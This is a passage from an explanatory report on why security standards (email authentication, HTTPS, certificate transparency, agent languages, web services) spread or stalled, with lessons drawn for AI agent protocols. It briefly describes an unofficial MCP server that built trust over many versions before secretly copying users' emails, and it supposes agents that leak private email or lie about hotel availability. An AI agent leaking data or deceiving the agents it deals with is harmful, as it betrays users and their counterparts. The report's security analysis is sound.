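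SPF's inventors stored their entries in DNS as general-purpose text because a dedicated record type was hard to get at the time. DNS experts later insisted on a dedicated type, and the specification told domain owners to publish at least one of the two. If a sender published only the new type and a receiver looked only for the old one, the receiver would miss the entry even though both complied with the specification. Fewer than 2% of domains ever used the new type, because the text entries already worked.

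MARID's failure explains only a few of the twenty years. SPF spread without a finished standard, and the IETF published DKIM in 2007. In December 2013 Google reported that 91% of the non-spam mail reaching Gmail came from senders who used SPF or DKIM. The remaining 9% was still far too much legitimate mail for Gmail to reject.

### Yahoo's strict policy and the attempted repair

A group of mail providers and large senders first published DMARC in 2012. It suited banks and payment companies, whose mail goes straight to customers. In April 2014 Yahoo applied "p=reject" to yahoo.com, the domain of its ordinary users. Spammers had been using stolen address books to send mail in Yahoo users' names to those users' contacts, and the policy let other providers refuse those messages.

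The policy also affected every Yahoo user who posted to a mailing list. John Levine, later co-editor of the revised DMARC standard, reported the damage under the subject line "Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's". AOL adopted the same policy later that month. The policy let Yahoo immediately stop much of a real attack, while list operators and subscribers at other providers dealt with most of the disruption.

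List operators responded by changing the From line. Some replace the author's address with the list's own, while others encode it in an address at the list's domain, so that bob@example.com becomes bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Either way, the From domain belongs to the list, which can sign the message and pass DMARC. But readers see a different sender, and the check authenticates the list instead of the author. Herr and Levine call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established.

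The IETF planned to fix this with ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), which it finalised in 2019. In the example, the list's server would record that Ana's message had passed its checks on arrival, add the footer, and then sign both the record and the altered message. The next server could do the same. Ben's provider could then verify the chain of signatures and accept the message despite the DMARC failure.

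This works only if Ben's provider trusts the list. A spammer can run a server that signs a statement that a forged message was genuine on arrival, and the signature will be valid. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, conclude that receivers would have needed a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, which nobody managed to build. Early adopters kept lists of approved forwarders instead. ARC also showed who had handled a message but not what they had changed, so a valid chain could end in a message with entirely different text.

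Not everyone accepts that ARC failed. On the DMARC group's mailing list, Seth (2026) reported evidence of strong adoption in places. That is compatible with the experience of Adams and Levine, who found ARC useful inside single organisations or between partners who already trusted each other. The evidence for ARC on the open internet is poor. *DKIM2* (2026), by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, reports that most receivers say they cannot use or trust ARC signatures. Even so, *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* (Touil, 2026) reports that the DMARC group's chair proposed in November 2026 to postpone ARC's formal retirement until its successor is ready.

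### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft make authentication compulsory

For a long time, neither senders nor receivers had much reason to act first. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 legitimate messages and 90 of them lack authentication. If it rejects unauthenticated mail, its users lose those 90 messages and blame the provider. If it accepts them, their senders have no reason to start authenticating their mail.

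A provider as large as Gmail can end this standoff by setting a deadline, because businesses that send newsletters need to reach its users. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced similar rules that would apply from February 2024. Google defined a bulk sender as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and their From domain must align with the domain checked by SPF or DKIM. They must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Google first returned temporary errors for some non-compliant mail and later began rejecting messages. In May 2025, Microsoft began applying comparable authentication rules to high-volume senders to its consumer mail services.

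Direct Message News' *DKIM sat unused for a generation* (2026) attributes enforcement to losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Those losses are at most part of the explanation, since many of these frauds use hijacked accounts or lookalike domains, which DMARC doesn't stop. Despite the article's title, DKIM was widely used by 2013, when Google reported signatures on about three-quarters of the mail reaching Gmail.

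Adoption rose sharply after the rules arrived. In 2015, a team led by Zakir Durumeric found DMARC entries at only about 1% of the most popular domains. EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC services, found valid entries at about 27% of 1.8 million leading domains in 2023 and about 48% in 2025. Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024. The surveys cover different domains, and other pressures also encouraged adoption, including a 2017 order that required US civilian agencies to use reject policies. But the timing and Google's traffic figures strongly suggest that the rules had a large effect.

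Few domain owners enforce DMARC, even though Gmail now rejects some mail that lacks authentication. EasyDMARC's 2025 survey found "p=reject", the policy that asks receivers to block mail forging a domain's name, on under 8% of the domains. The bulk-sender rules accept "p=none", so a company can comply without requesting the protection DMARC was designed to provide.

Google asks less of small senders, requiring only SPF or DKIM below the threshold. But a local association that runs its own mail server still has to manage keys and DNS entries, and it often depends on the kind of forwarding that breaks the checks. Herr and Levine give the example of an address such as finance@association.example, which forwards mail to whoever is treasurer that year. Before a domain with ordinary users moves to "p=reject", they want its owner to spend at least a month on "p=none" and at least another month on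 "p=quarantine", studying the reports. A large company can assign staff to this, but a small one will probably pay a mail host, which may well be Google or Microsoft. Rules meant to reduce forgery are therefore also likely to concentrate email in the companies that wrote them.

### The revised DMARC and DKIM2

The IETF published a revised DMARC on 20 May 2026. According to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), the work began in 2019 and DMARC is now on the Standards Track, the IETF's route to formal standards. The previous version was only informational. The revision does not solve the mailing-list problem. Herr and Levine write that receivers "must not" reject a message solely because of a reject policy, but concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that the advice is unlikely to change this.

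DKIM2 is the more ambitious attempt. It remains a draft, most recently Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, dated 1 November. Ana's message to the list would travel like this:

1. The hotel's server signs the message, and the signature covers the envelope addresses, including the recipient, hoteliers@list.example.
2. The list's server adds its subject tag and footer. It attaches a "recipe" for undoing both changes, then signs the new version with Ben as the recipient.
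3. Ben's provider checks the list's signature and confirms that the message was meant for Ben. It applies the recipe, recovers Ana's original text and checks the hotel's signature against it.

If Ana's message had twelve lines, the recipe would look roughly like this:

```
{ "h": { "subject": [ { "d": ["Rooms in May"] } ] },
  "b": [ { "c": [1, 12] } ] }
```

The first line restores the old subject. The second copies lines 1 to 12 of the body, which leaves out the footer. Ben's provider could learn from ARC only that the list had handled the message, but this method identifies each edit and who made it.

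Signing the recipient's address helps against a separate attack called replay. A spammer can open an account with a reputable provider, send one message to another of their own accounts, and resend the signed copy to millions of people. The DKIM signature stays valid because it does not have to cover the recipient. In *DKIM2*, Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2025) expect that signed recipients and timestamps will expose most such copies. They also want failed-delivery notices to travel back along the signed path, so that the notices no longer reach people whose addresses a spammer forged.

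Receivers must still trust some intermediaries under DKIM2, so Word to the Wise goes too far in concluding that "no one needs to trust an intermediary". A recipe shows what the list added, but Ben's provider must still decide whether a new link in the footer is harmless. A server may also declare that it cannot recreate the earlier text. This is expected of security gateways that remove attachments and rewrite links, and the receiver then has to rely on its contract with the gateway's operator. The chain is also complete only if every forwarder adopts DKIM2, which gives small operators another system to maintain.

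Deployment has barely begun. Stalwart, a mail server maker, announced support for an earlier draft in July 2026. The IETF is preparing to test DKIM2 signing on its own lists, starting with the one where engineers discuss DKIM (Touil, 2026, *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists*). The lists will keep rewriting From addresses during the test, which is sensible because the DMARC standard published in May recognises only SPF and the original DKIM. A receiver that follows it would still fail Ana's message if the list left her From line unaltered.

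### What carries over to agent protocols

Microsoft asked for no money for its patent licence, but open-source developers still rejected the terms. A company that contributes a patented method to an agent protocol would face the same objection unless its licence passes automatically to everyone who receives the software. MARID is only one case, and a confused one, but granting such a licence is a small concession compared with the risk of rejection.

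Intermediaries will probably cause more trouble for agents than they have for email. A mailing list makes mechanical edits, which DKIM2 can describe in a few lines. An assistant that turns "somewhere quiet near the river, nothing fancy" into a structured booking request has interpreted the message, and no such description can show that the interpretation was right. DKIM2 could preserve the traveller's original words beside the new request, which would help in a dispute. Signed delegation between agents must also establish what each agent had permission to change.

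Email also shows that a check can appear to work for years because nobody acts on its results. DMARC's reporting mode addresses this well. A payment company could similarly run a new spending check for a month without blocking anything, see which legitimate purchases would have failed, and fix the causes before it starts refusing payments. The danger is that the company never starts blocking, just as many domains have stayed at "p=none".

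The IETF could publish rules for email, but enforcing them depended on companies that could refuse mail, such as Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. Browser makers have similar power over websites. For agents, payment companies and the suppliers of the leading models might have it, and the model suppliers could also refuse old protocol versions. The big mail providers enforced selectively, requiring the checks that reduced their own spam, while forwarded mail was still rejected in ways the IETF had advised against. Companies with this power over agents may likewise be quick to demand proof of who is calling their systems, but slower to support features that mainly protect other people, such as a reliable way for the traveller to cancel.

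## How did secure web connections become the default, when other security upgrades stalled?

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the network between a visitor and a website can read or change a page, and the visitor can't tell whether the server belongs to the organization it claims to represent. HTTPS runs the same protocol inside an encrypted connection. For its first two decades it mainly protected payments, but it now covers almost all browsing. Other upgrades of a similar age have reached half of their potential users or fewer. Much of the difference comes from browser makers, who could check every connection and could eventually reject insecure ones.

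### How a browser checks a website

Encryption alone isn't enough, since a visitor can have a perfectly private conversation with an impostor. A website therefore needs a certificate, a file that ties its domain name to a public key. A certificate authority signs the file after testing that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a random value in the domain's DNS entry. When Ben visits the hotel's website at https://aurora.example, the browser goes through these steps:

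1. It receives the hotel's certificate, along with the certificate of the intermediate authority that signed it.
2. It checks that the name on the hotel's certificate is aurora.example and that the certificate has not expired.
3. It checks the intermediate's signature on the hotel's certificate, then a root authority's signature on the intermediate's certificate. The root must be on a list that comes with the browser or operating system.
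4. It makes the server prove that it holds the private key matching the certificate, and the two sides agree on encryption keys for the visit.

The weakness is in step 3, where the browser accepts any authority on its list, whichever one the hotel chose. Suppose there are 100 independent authorities and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, and a breach at any of them endangers every website. The hotel can't reduce this risk by picking the most careful authority, because a criminal will go to the least careful one.

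In 2011 an intruder issued false certificates through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world trusted. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for google.com and all its subdomains.

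Attackers used that certificate to intercept Google traffic. They probably corrupted DNS answers, so that people who typed a Google address reached a different server. That server presented the DigiNotar certificate, and most browsers accepted it. The investigators counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They treat this count as a very rough estimate of the number of users affected.

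DigiNotar kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The public learned of it because someone in Iran received a warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about the warning on a forum. Google's browser, Chrome, already made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, a protection few other websites could count on.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the activity logs stored on them. Since nobody could establish what DigiNotar's servers had signed, browser makers rejected all of the company's certificates, including some used by Dutch government websites. The company went bankrupt (De Tomas Colatin, *DigiNotar (2011)*).

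### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's false certificates stayed hidden because DigiNotar had the only record of them. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities publish the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can read. The documentation by Certificate Transparency, the project behind the system, describes a sequence that would work like this for the hotel:

1. The authority tests that the hotel controls aurora.example and draws up a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it.
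2. The authority sends the precertificate to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches the timestamps to the final certificate and signs it. The hotel installs it as usual.
5. Ben's browser checks the chain of signatures and then the timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two, and they reject a certificate that lacks them.
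6. Monitors, which anyone can run, keep reading the logs and alert the hotel when a certificate for its domain appears.

The precertificate gets around a circular problem. The certificate has to carry the timestamps, but a log can't timestamp something it hasn't received.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't alter or remove them without detection. They rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely if the underlying file changes at all. A log combines its hashes in pairs to form a Merkle tree. With four certificates, the tree looks like this:

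```
a = hash(certificate 1)     c = hash(certificate 3)
b = hash(certificate 2)     d = hash(certificate 4)
e = hash(a, b)              f = hash(c, d)
root = hash(e, f)
```

The log signs the root. If its operator later alters certificate 2, b, e and the root change, and the new root no longer matches the signed one. To prove that certificate 2 is in the log, the operator only needs to supply a and f, which anyone can combine with the certificate to recompute the root. In a log of about a million certificates, such a proof needs 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

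If an intruder repeated the DigiNotar attack today, Chrome and Safari would reject a false google.com certificate that had no timestamps. A false certificate with timestamps should appear in public logs within about a day, where Google could find it. In 2011, seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and the forum post.

The system doesn't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate. An attack that lasts a few hours can succeed before anybody reads the log, and a small hotel may have nobody monitoring the logs for it. The logs also needed the browsers' backing to become universal. Encryption Consulting, a security company, says Chrome began enforcing logging in April 2018 and Safari in October 2018. From then on, if an authority sold a certificate without logging it, the certificate did not work in those browsers.

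### How browser makers discipline authorities

Public logs also let outsiders check whether a certificate authority follows the rules, as Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* points out. If it doesn't, a browser maker can remove it from the list of trusted roots.

Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, after a post on a Mozilla mailing list in January 2017 drew attention to some questionable ones. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Chrome withdrew its trust in stages to give websites time to switch. Certificates issued before June 2016 stopped working in April 2018, and the rest from Symantec's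 old systems followed in October. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, rather than build a new system that browsers would trust.

Entrust, another large authority, had no comparable scandal, but Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome's policy requires an authority's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of trusting it, and Google decided that Entrust no longer met this test. Chrome still accepted Entrust certificates with log timestamps up to 11 November 2024 but rejected later ones.

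The logs made that cut-off hard to evade, because authorities can't backdate a timestamp that somebody else's log has signed. Authorities had several times put false dates on their own certificates to get around new rules, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), a proposal in the voluntary body where authorities and browser makers agree on common requirements.

The CA/Browser Forum adopts a rule only if two-thirds of the voting certificate authorities and a majority of the voting browser makers support it, so on paper either group can block the other. Three ballots on shortening certificate lifetimes show how effective that veto is in practice. The first was *Ballot 185* (2017) and the latest was *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

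| Year of ballot | Authorities for and against | Browser makers and similar members for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 to 24 | 2 to 2 | Failed |
| 2019 | 11 to 20 | 7 to 0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 25 to 0 | 4 to 0 | Passed |

Entrust voted against the 2019 proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes. Its reasons included the lack of a thorough security analysis and a poll in which 81% of DigiCert's responding customers opposed the change (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*). In the same poll, 70% used no automation to replace certificates, so shorter lifetimes meant more manual work for them.

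The veto lasted about five months. In February 2020, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020), Apple told the Forum that Safari would reject certificates issued from that September if they were valid for more than 398 days. That limit was close to the one the authorities had voted down. The authorities could still sell longer certificates, but few websites would want one that failed on every iPhone.

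In 2025, no certificate authority opposed a much steeper cut in certificate lifetimes, to be phased in over three years. GlobalSign and GoDaddy, which had voted no in both earlier ballots, voted yes. Some authorities may have changed their minds on the merits, or found that their customers had automated the work. But they also knew by then that the browser makers could impose a limit without them, and voting at least gave them some say over the timetable.

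Browser makers can set rules faster when they act alone. On 3 December 2026, the Chrome team announced in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that it intends to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a digital signature method, from 15 March 2027. The change is part of an accelerated move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Owners of affected websites have just over three months to get a new certificate.

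### How HTTPS spread

Netscape, an early browser company, developed the encryption behind HTTPS in the mid-1990s. The IETF took it over under the name TLS in 1999 and published the HTTPS specification in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues recount that HTTPS was still used mainly for financial transactions after that, because payment card rules required it. Other website owners had to buy a certificate and complete an installation that even specialists found difficult, all to fix a problem most of their visitors could not see.

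| Year | Use of HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% of page loads in Chrome |
| 2017 | About half of the most popular websites by default, and a minority of smaller ones |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome |
| 2025 | Nearly 97% to over 99% of Chrome page loads from public websites, depending on the operating system |

The 2017 figures are from Bucknall and colleagues, and the others are from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Counts of websites and counts of page loads can differ widely because a few large sites account for much of the traffic.

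Three changes came close together. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the hotel's server can request one, pass the test of domain control, and install and renew the certificate without anyone's help. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome began to label HTTP pages "Not Secure".

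Bucknall and colleagues credit all three. The figures don't show how much each contributed, but the order of events helps somewhat. The general warning arrived in 2018, so it can't explain the rise before then, although website owners who knew it was coming may have acted early. Federal websites are a small part of the web, so the mandate probably mattered more as an example than through its direct effect. Free certificates are the most plausible cause of the spread to small websites, where price and difficulty had been the main obstacles.

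Free certificates and the label did not make all web traffic secure. From about 2020, the share of secure page loads barely changed. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that many had not given the switch attention, though it was not especially hard for them. Much of the remaining insecure traffic went to private addresses, such as the one for a home router's settings page. No certificate authority can vouch for an address like 192.168.0.1, because many networks use the same one.

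The label also had flaws as a warning. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people overlook it and that it never appears on a page that instantly redirects to another. It also comes too late, after the browser has sent and received data over the insecure connection. In October 2026 Chrome therefore began asking all users for permission before opening a public website without HTTPS. This strongly discourages insecure visits but does not block them.

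### Three upgrades without a browser

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS. The hotel signs its entries, and the DNS operator that looks up the address for Ben can check that nobody has altered the answer. This protects against forged answers like those the attackers in Iran probably used. The IETF introduced the current version in 2005, yet Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in the single digits. The hotel has to manage keys, and a mistake could make its domain unreachable, while the benefit goes to visitors whose DNS operators check signatures. HTTPS has also reduced that benefit, since a visitor sent to the wrong server will normally get a certificate error.

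RPKI protects the routes between networks. Each network announces which IP addresses it can reach, and without a check it can announce somebody else's addresses and attract their traffic. With RPKI, the holder of the addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce them, and other networks can drop announcements that contradict the record. Coverage has only recently reached 50%. Publishing a record gives the holder little protection unless many other networks check it.

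IPv6 mainly adds addresses rather than security, but its early adopters also gained little in return for the extra cost of running it alongside IPv4.

| Upgrade | Who pays | Who benefits | What a refusal of the old kind would cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Website owners | Visitors, and owners whose pages others might alter | A browser would obstruct a few percent of page loads at most | 95–99% of Chrome page loads |
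| DNSSEC | Domain owners and DNS operators | People who look up the domain | A DNS operator would lose more than nine-tenths of domains | Under 10% |
| RPKI | Network operators | Holders of the addresses and their users | A network would lose about half of all routes | About 50% |
| IPv6 | Networks and websites that run both versions | Mostly networks short of IPv4 addresses | A website would lose about half of its visitors | About 50% of users |

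A network can safely drop a route that contradicts a signed record, and a DNS operator can reject an answer with a broken signature. But neither can realistically reject everything unsigned, so leaving routes and domains unsigned remains easy. Chrome could not have refused all HTTP in 2015 either, because more than half of page loads used it.

### A small model of adoption

Suppose that each party that adopts a secure protocol loses c and gains bx, where x is the share of other parties that have already adopted it. Adopting is worthwhile when bx is greater than c, or x is greater than c/b. Adoption stalls below that share, but above it each new adopter makes the next one more likely.

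If adopting costs €30 and the gain rises with the share of parties that have adopted, up to €100, the threshold is 30%. At 20% adoption, the next party would gain only €20, so it stays out. At 40%, it would gain €40, €10 more than it spends. Two networks with identical costs and benefits can therefore end up in opposite states if one starts above the threshold and the other below it. A mandate helps if it covers enough parties to raise adoption above the threshold. Otherwise, it does little for the parties it doesn't cover.

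Free tools lower the cost, c. If c falls from €30 to €10, the threshold drops to 10%, and the network that had stalled at 20% starts to grow.

A gatekeeper lowers the payoff from staying insecure, which has been zero so far. Suppose the hotel earns €100 from visitors who use a certain browser, and a warning turns away a fifth of them. The hotel then loses p = €20 if it does not adopt. Adopting is the better choice when bx − c is greater than −p, so the threshold becomes (c − p)/b. At the original cost of €30, the threshold is 10%, as low as the free tools made it. If the browser refused the connection, p would be €100, and adopting would be the better choice even for the first hotel.

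The model fits DNSSEC and RPKI better than it fits HTTPS. A hotel that signs its DNS entries has to wait for DNS operators to check them, but a hotel that adopted HTTPS in 2005 did not have to wait for other hotels because its visitors' browsers already supported it. For a small website, the cost of HTTPS exceeded the gain however many others had adopted it. With a gain of €20 and a cost of €30, c/b is 1.5, so the share of adopters would have to exceed 150%, which is impossible. Only a lower cost or a penalty for not adopting could help, and HTTPS had both. Bucknall and colleagues draw on HTTPS for ways to overcome network effects in agent protocols, but it is better evidence for how to overcome high costs and weak incentives.

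The model also omits the risk a gatekeeper takes by refusing connections. A browser that blocks too many websites loses users to its rivals, much as mail providers feared losing legitimate messages. Google tested the new warning on a small share of users before changing the default, and Thompson and colleagues report that the median user saw fewer than one a week. Strict enforcement became practical only after cheaper certificates, softer warnings and voluntary adoption had moved most traffic to secure connections. For agent protocols, this suggests making the secure option free and easy first and refusing the alternative later, which still requires someone with the power to refuse it.

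### Who could refuse insecure agents?

Bucknall and colleagues suggest agent versions of the three changes that helped HTTPS. Someone could offer free, automatic scanning of MCP servers, large companies and government agencies could insist on verified servers, and MCP's official development kits could alert the user when an agent connects to an unverified one. The alert is the weakest of these because people miss warnings even when they are looking at the page, and an agent that books hotels overnight may have nobody watching. To be effective, the kit would have to refuse the connection by default, and a developer could still change the code to allow it.

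A recent incident shows how much protection depends on the browser. In October 2026 a researcher called Wayne proved possession of the private keys of eight intermediate certificate authorities run by the company eMudhra by signing the same short message with each key. Anyone with one of these keys could impersonate any website. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Chrome and Firefox blocked the authorities on 17 October, the day Wayne reported the problem, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome users did not have to restart. But many other programs don't receive notice of such blocks, and continued to trust the authorities until someone updated the software. An agent that calls tools without opening a browser may well depend on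 such a program.

Browsers also have simple things to check, such as whether a signature is valid and whether a certificate has its timestamps. Software could similarly check whether a payment token carries a spending limit or whether an Agent Card has a valid signature. It can't reliably check whether a tool's description is honest or whether the hotel agent has understood the traveller. A gatekeeper for agents could therefore enforce some safety features much more easily than others.

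Suppliers of AI models have the widest reach. In their own apps, they run the software that connects to tools, so they could refuse a server that doesn't meet a standard. When another company builds an agent on the same model, that company's software usually makes the connection, and the model supplier may never learn which token the agent used. If people download a model and run it themselves, the supplier has no part in the connection. Model suppliers also compete on how much their agents can do. If 40% of tools met the standard, the first supplier to insist on it would lose access to the other 60% while its rivals kept it.

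App stores and tool registries can reject a program before anyone installs it, but the program may change afterwards. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that "built trust over 15 versions" before it began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. Checking only the first version would not have caught this. A browser, by contrast, checks a website's certificate again on later visits. MCP's own registry relies on community moderation and has put off source code scanning until a later version.

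Cloud platforms host many agents and tools, and could block connections to servers they consider unsafe. They would usually know which server an agent contacted, but HTTPS would hide what the agent sent unless the customer routed its traffic through a gateway the platform could inspect. A customer who disliked the rules could also move the agent to another platform or an office computer.

Payment networks seem closest to browsers in their power to enforce a standard, though only for purchases. A card payment has to pass through one, whichever model or protocol the agent uses. In the trip to Lisbon, the network could decline the €420 charge unless it came with a signed mandate showing the traveller's €450 limit. The banks in the network bear part of the cost of fraud, so they have a reason to require mandates. But the network can't block an agent from deleting files or leaking private email,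 because those actions involve no payment. The card industry required encryption for its own transactions early in the history of HTTPS, but most of the web remained unencrypted for years afterwards.

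## Why did earlier agent languages, service directories and open messaging fail to last?

Engineers designed common languages for software agents in the 1990s, and in 2000 several large companies announced a public directory of online services. Neither came into wide public use. Open instant messaging did better until its largest provider left. These efforts had different weaknesses, and AI agent protocols don't share all of them.

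### Languages defined by beliefs

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came from a research programme funded by DARPA, the agency that had paid for TCP/IP. Finin, Weber and colleagues published an early draft, *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, in 1993. The designers borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action, such as informing, requesting or promising. A KQML message therefore names the kind of act first and then gives its content. For example, a message in UMBC's *The KQML Language* uses "ask-one" to ask a server for the price of an IBM share.

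The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry consortium founded in 1996, produced a second language with the same basic form. Travel was one of its first target uses, and *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) illustrates the language with a hotel booking. Adapted to the trip to Lisbon and simplified, it looks like this:

```
(request
  :sender    assistant
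  :receiver  hotel-agent
  :content   "(book-room :size double :arrival 4-May :departure 7-May)"
  :language  FIPA-SL0
  :ontology  Hotel
  :protocol  FIPA-Request)
```

The "ontology" is the vocabulary that defines terms such as "book-room". Both agents must know the Hotel vocabulary before they can interact. The last line names the expected sequence of messages, in which the hotel agent agrees or refuses and later reports the result.

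FIPA standardised 22 kinds of act and defined them by the beliefs and intentions of the agents. Its rule for "inform", as set out by FIPA (2002), is roughly:

```
Agent i may inform agent j that p only if:
    B(i, p)   and   not B(i, Bif(j, p) or Uif(j, p))
Intended effect:
    B(j, p)
```

B(i, p) means i believes p. Bif(j, p) means j already believes either p or its opposite, and Uif(j, p) means j leans one way without being sure. The hotel agent may therefore tell the assistant that a room is free only if it believes this and does not think the assistant already has a view.

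Suppose the hotel agent reports a free room when the hotel is full. If its data was an hour out of date, the agent believed what it sent and complied with the standard, but if it was lying, it broke the standard. The message is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell which happened. Reading the hotel agent's code might not help either, because few programs contain anything labelled as a belief.

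Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, has pressed this objection since the 1990s. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, still describes compliance as "impossible under mentalism", that is, under definitions based on mental states. The rule also forbids some useful messages. If the assistant wants to confirm a price of €420 at the end of a negotiation, it may not "inform" the hotel agent of the price, because it believes the hotel agent already knows it. FIPA also assumed that agents are sincere and left other cases out of scope, which Poslad considers unrealistic for online commerce.

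The critics proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An offer of a room at €420 would commit the hotel agent to that price if the assistant accepted within, say, an hour. Anyone with a copy of the messages could then check whether the hotel agent had kept its word. FIPA invited such proposals in about 2001, but its 2002 standard still defined messages by agents' beliefs. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011), Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, including Singh, agree that FIPA's definitions do not suit open systems, but they are less united about commitments. One of them, Frank Dignum, objects that a commitment does not determine how an agent behaves unless an institution enforces it.

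### How far deployment got

The dispute over beliefs probably did less damage than the attention it received suggests. According to Poslad, most developers ignored the formal definitions and relied on agreed sequences of messages. Labrou, Finin and Peng complain that questions of meaning had "monopolized the debate" and drawn attention away from practical ones.

The software could work, as most of the tests succeeded when four companies connected their separately built systems in Seoul in January 1999. Poslad found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications in 2003, and nearly 150 systems joined a test network called Agentcities. But in 2007 Poslad still thought widespread deployment was some way off. FIPA became part of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, in 2005, and a copy of its home page describes FIPA as "currently not active".

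The clearest reason for FIPA's limited uptake is that it started too early. Aparicio, Chiariglione and colleagues, who helped to lead the work, write in *FIPA* that the consortium was formed "not as a reaction to the then current problems" but to plan for future needs. Their travel assistant was meant to arrange a door-to-door journey and replan it on the way. In the late 1990s, many hotels had no online booking system for the assistant to call, and few travellers carried a device that could run it.

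FIPA's flexibility made matters worse. KQML had already split into dialects, and FIPA let developers choose which parts to implement. The only act every agent had to support was "not-understood", which reports that the agent couldn't understand a message, so two fully compliant agents might have no other act in common.

The language also had few safety features. Poslad notes that it had no acts for granting or forbidding permission. A "cancel" message meant only that the sender no longer wanted an action done, and FIPA stated that the receiver could ignore even an explicit request to stop. A2A's rule that the remote agent will attempt to cancel is a modest improvement.

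### SOAP, WS-* and the simpler web

From about 2000, Microsoft, IBM and others promoted "web services", a set of standards that let programs call one another over the internet. The basic message format, SOAP, wraps each request in an envelope written in XML, a markup language. The first request below shows how a search for a hotel room might look in SOAP. The second makes the same search in REST, a simpler style that uses the web's ordinary addresses and commands.

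```
POST /booking
<Envelope>
  <Header> security, addressing and delivery details </Header>
  <Body><FindRooms from="05-04" to="05-07"/></Body>
</Envelope>

GET /rooms?from=05-04&to=05-07
```

The header had room for a family of extensions called WS-*, because their names began with "WS-". WS-Security, for example, covered signatures and encryption, and WS-ReliableMessaging covered lost messages. Most extensions were optional, and five optional extensions give 2^5, or 32, combinations, even before counting versions. Two companies could therefore both support web services and still fail to connect. The industry set up another organisation, WS-I, to publish profiles of the combinations developers should use. OSI had suffered from similar complexity.

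A developer could type a REST request into a browser and read the answer. Amazon offered both REST and SOAP, and in 2003 the publisher Tim O'Reilly reported that 85% of the use was through REST, the simpler of the two. Many banks, telephone companies and government departments still use SOAP, but developers of new public services rarely choose it.

The simpler style made it harder to prove where a request came from. With WS-Security, the traveller's assistant could sign the booking request itself, and the signature would stay valid if a travel agency passed the signed part on unchanged. REST services usually rely on HTTPS, which protects each connection separately. The hotel knows its connection to the agency is secure but has no proof of what the assistant originally requested. MCP and A2A are closer to the simpler style and have the same gap unless developers add signatures.

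### The public directory closes

UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) was the directory standard for web services. Papazoglou's textbook *Web Services* (2008) compares an entry to a telephone book. "White pages" held contact details, "yellow pages" classified the business by industry, and "green pages" described its technical services. A program could in principle find a hotel company and connect to it without prior contact. OASIS's *UDDI Version 2.03 Data Structure Reference* (2002) lists about 40 kinds of SOAP message that programs used to search and update a UDDI directory.

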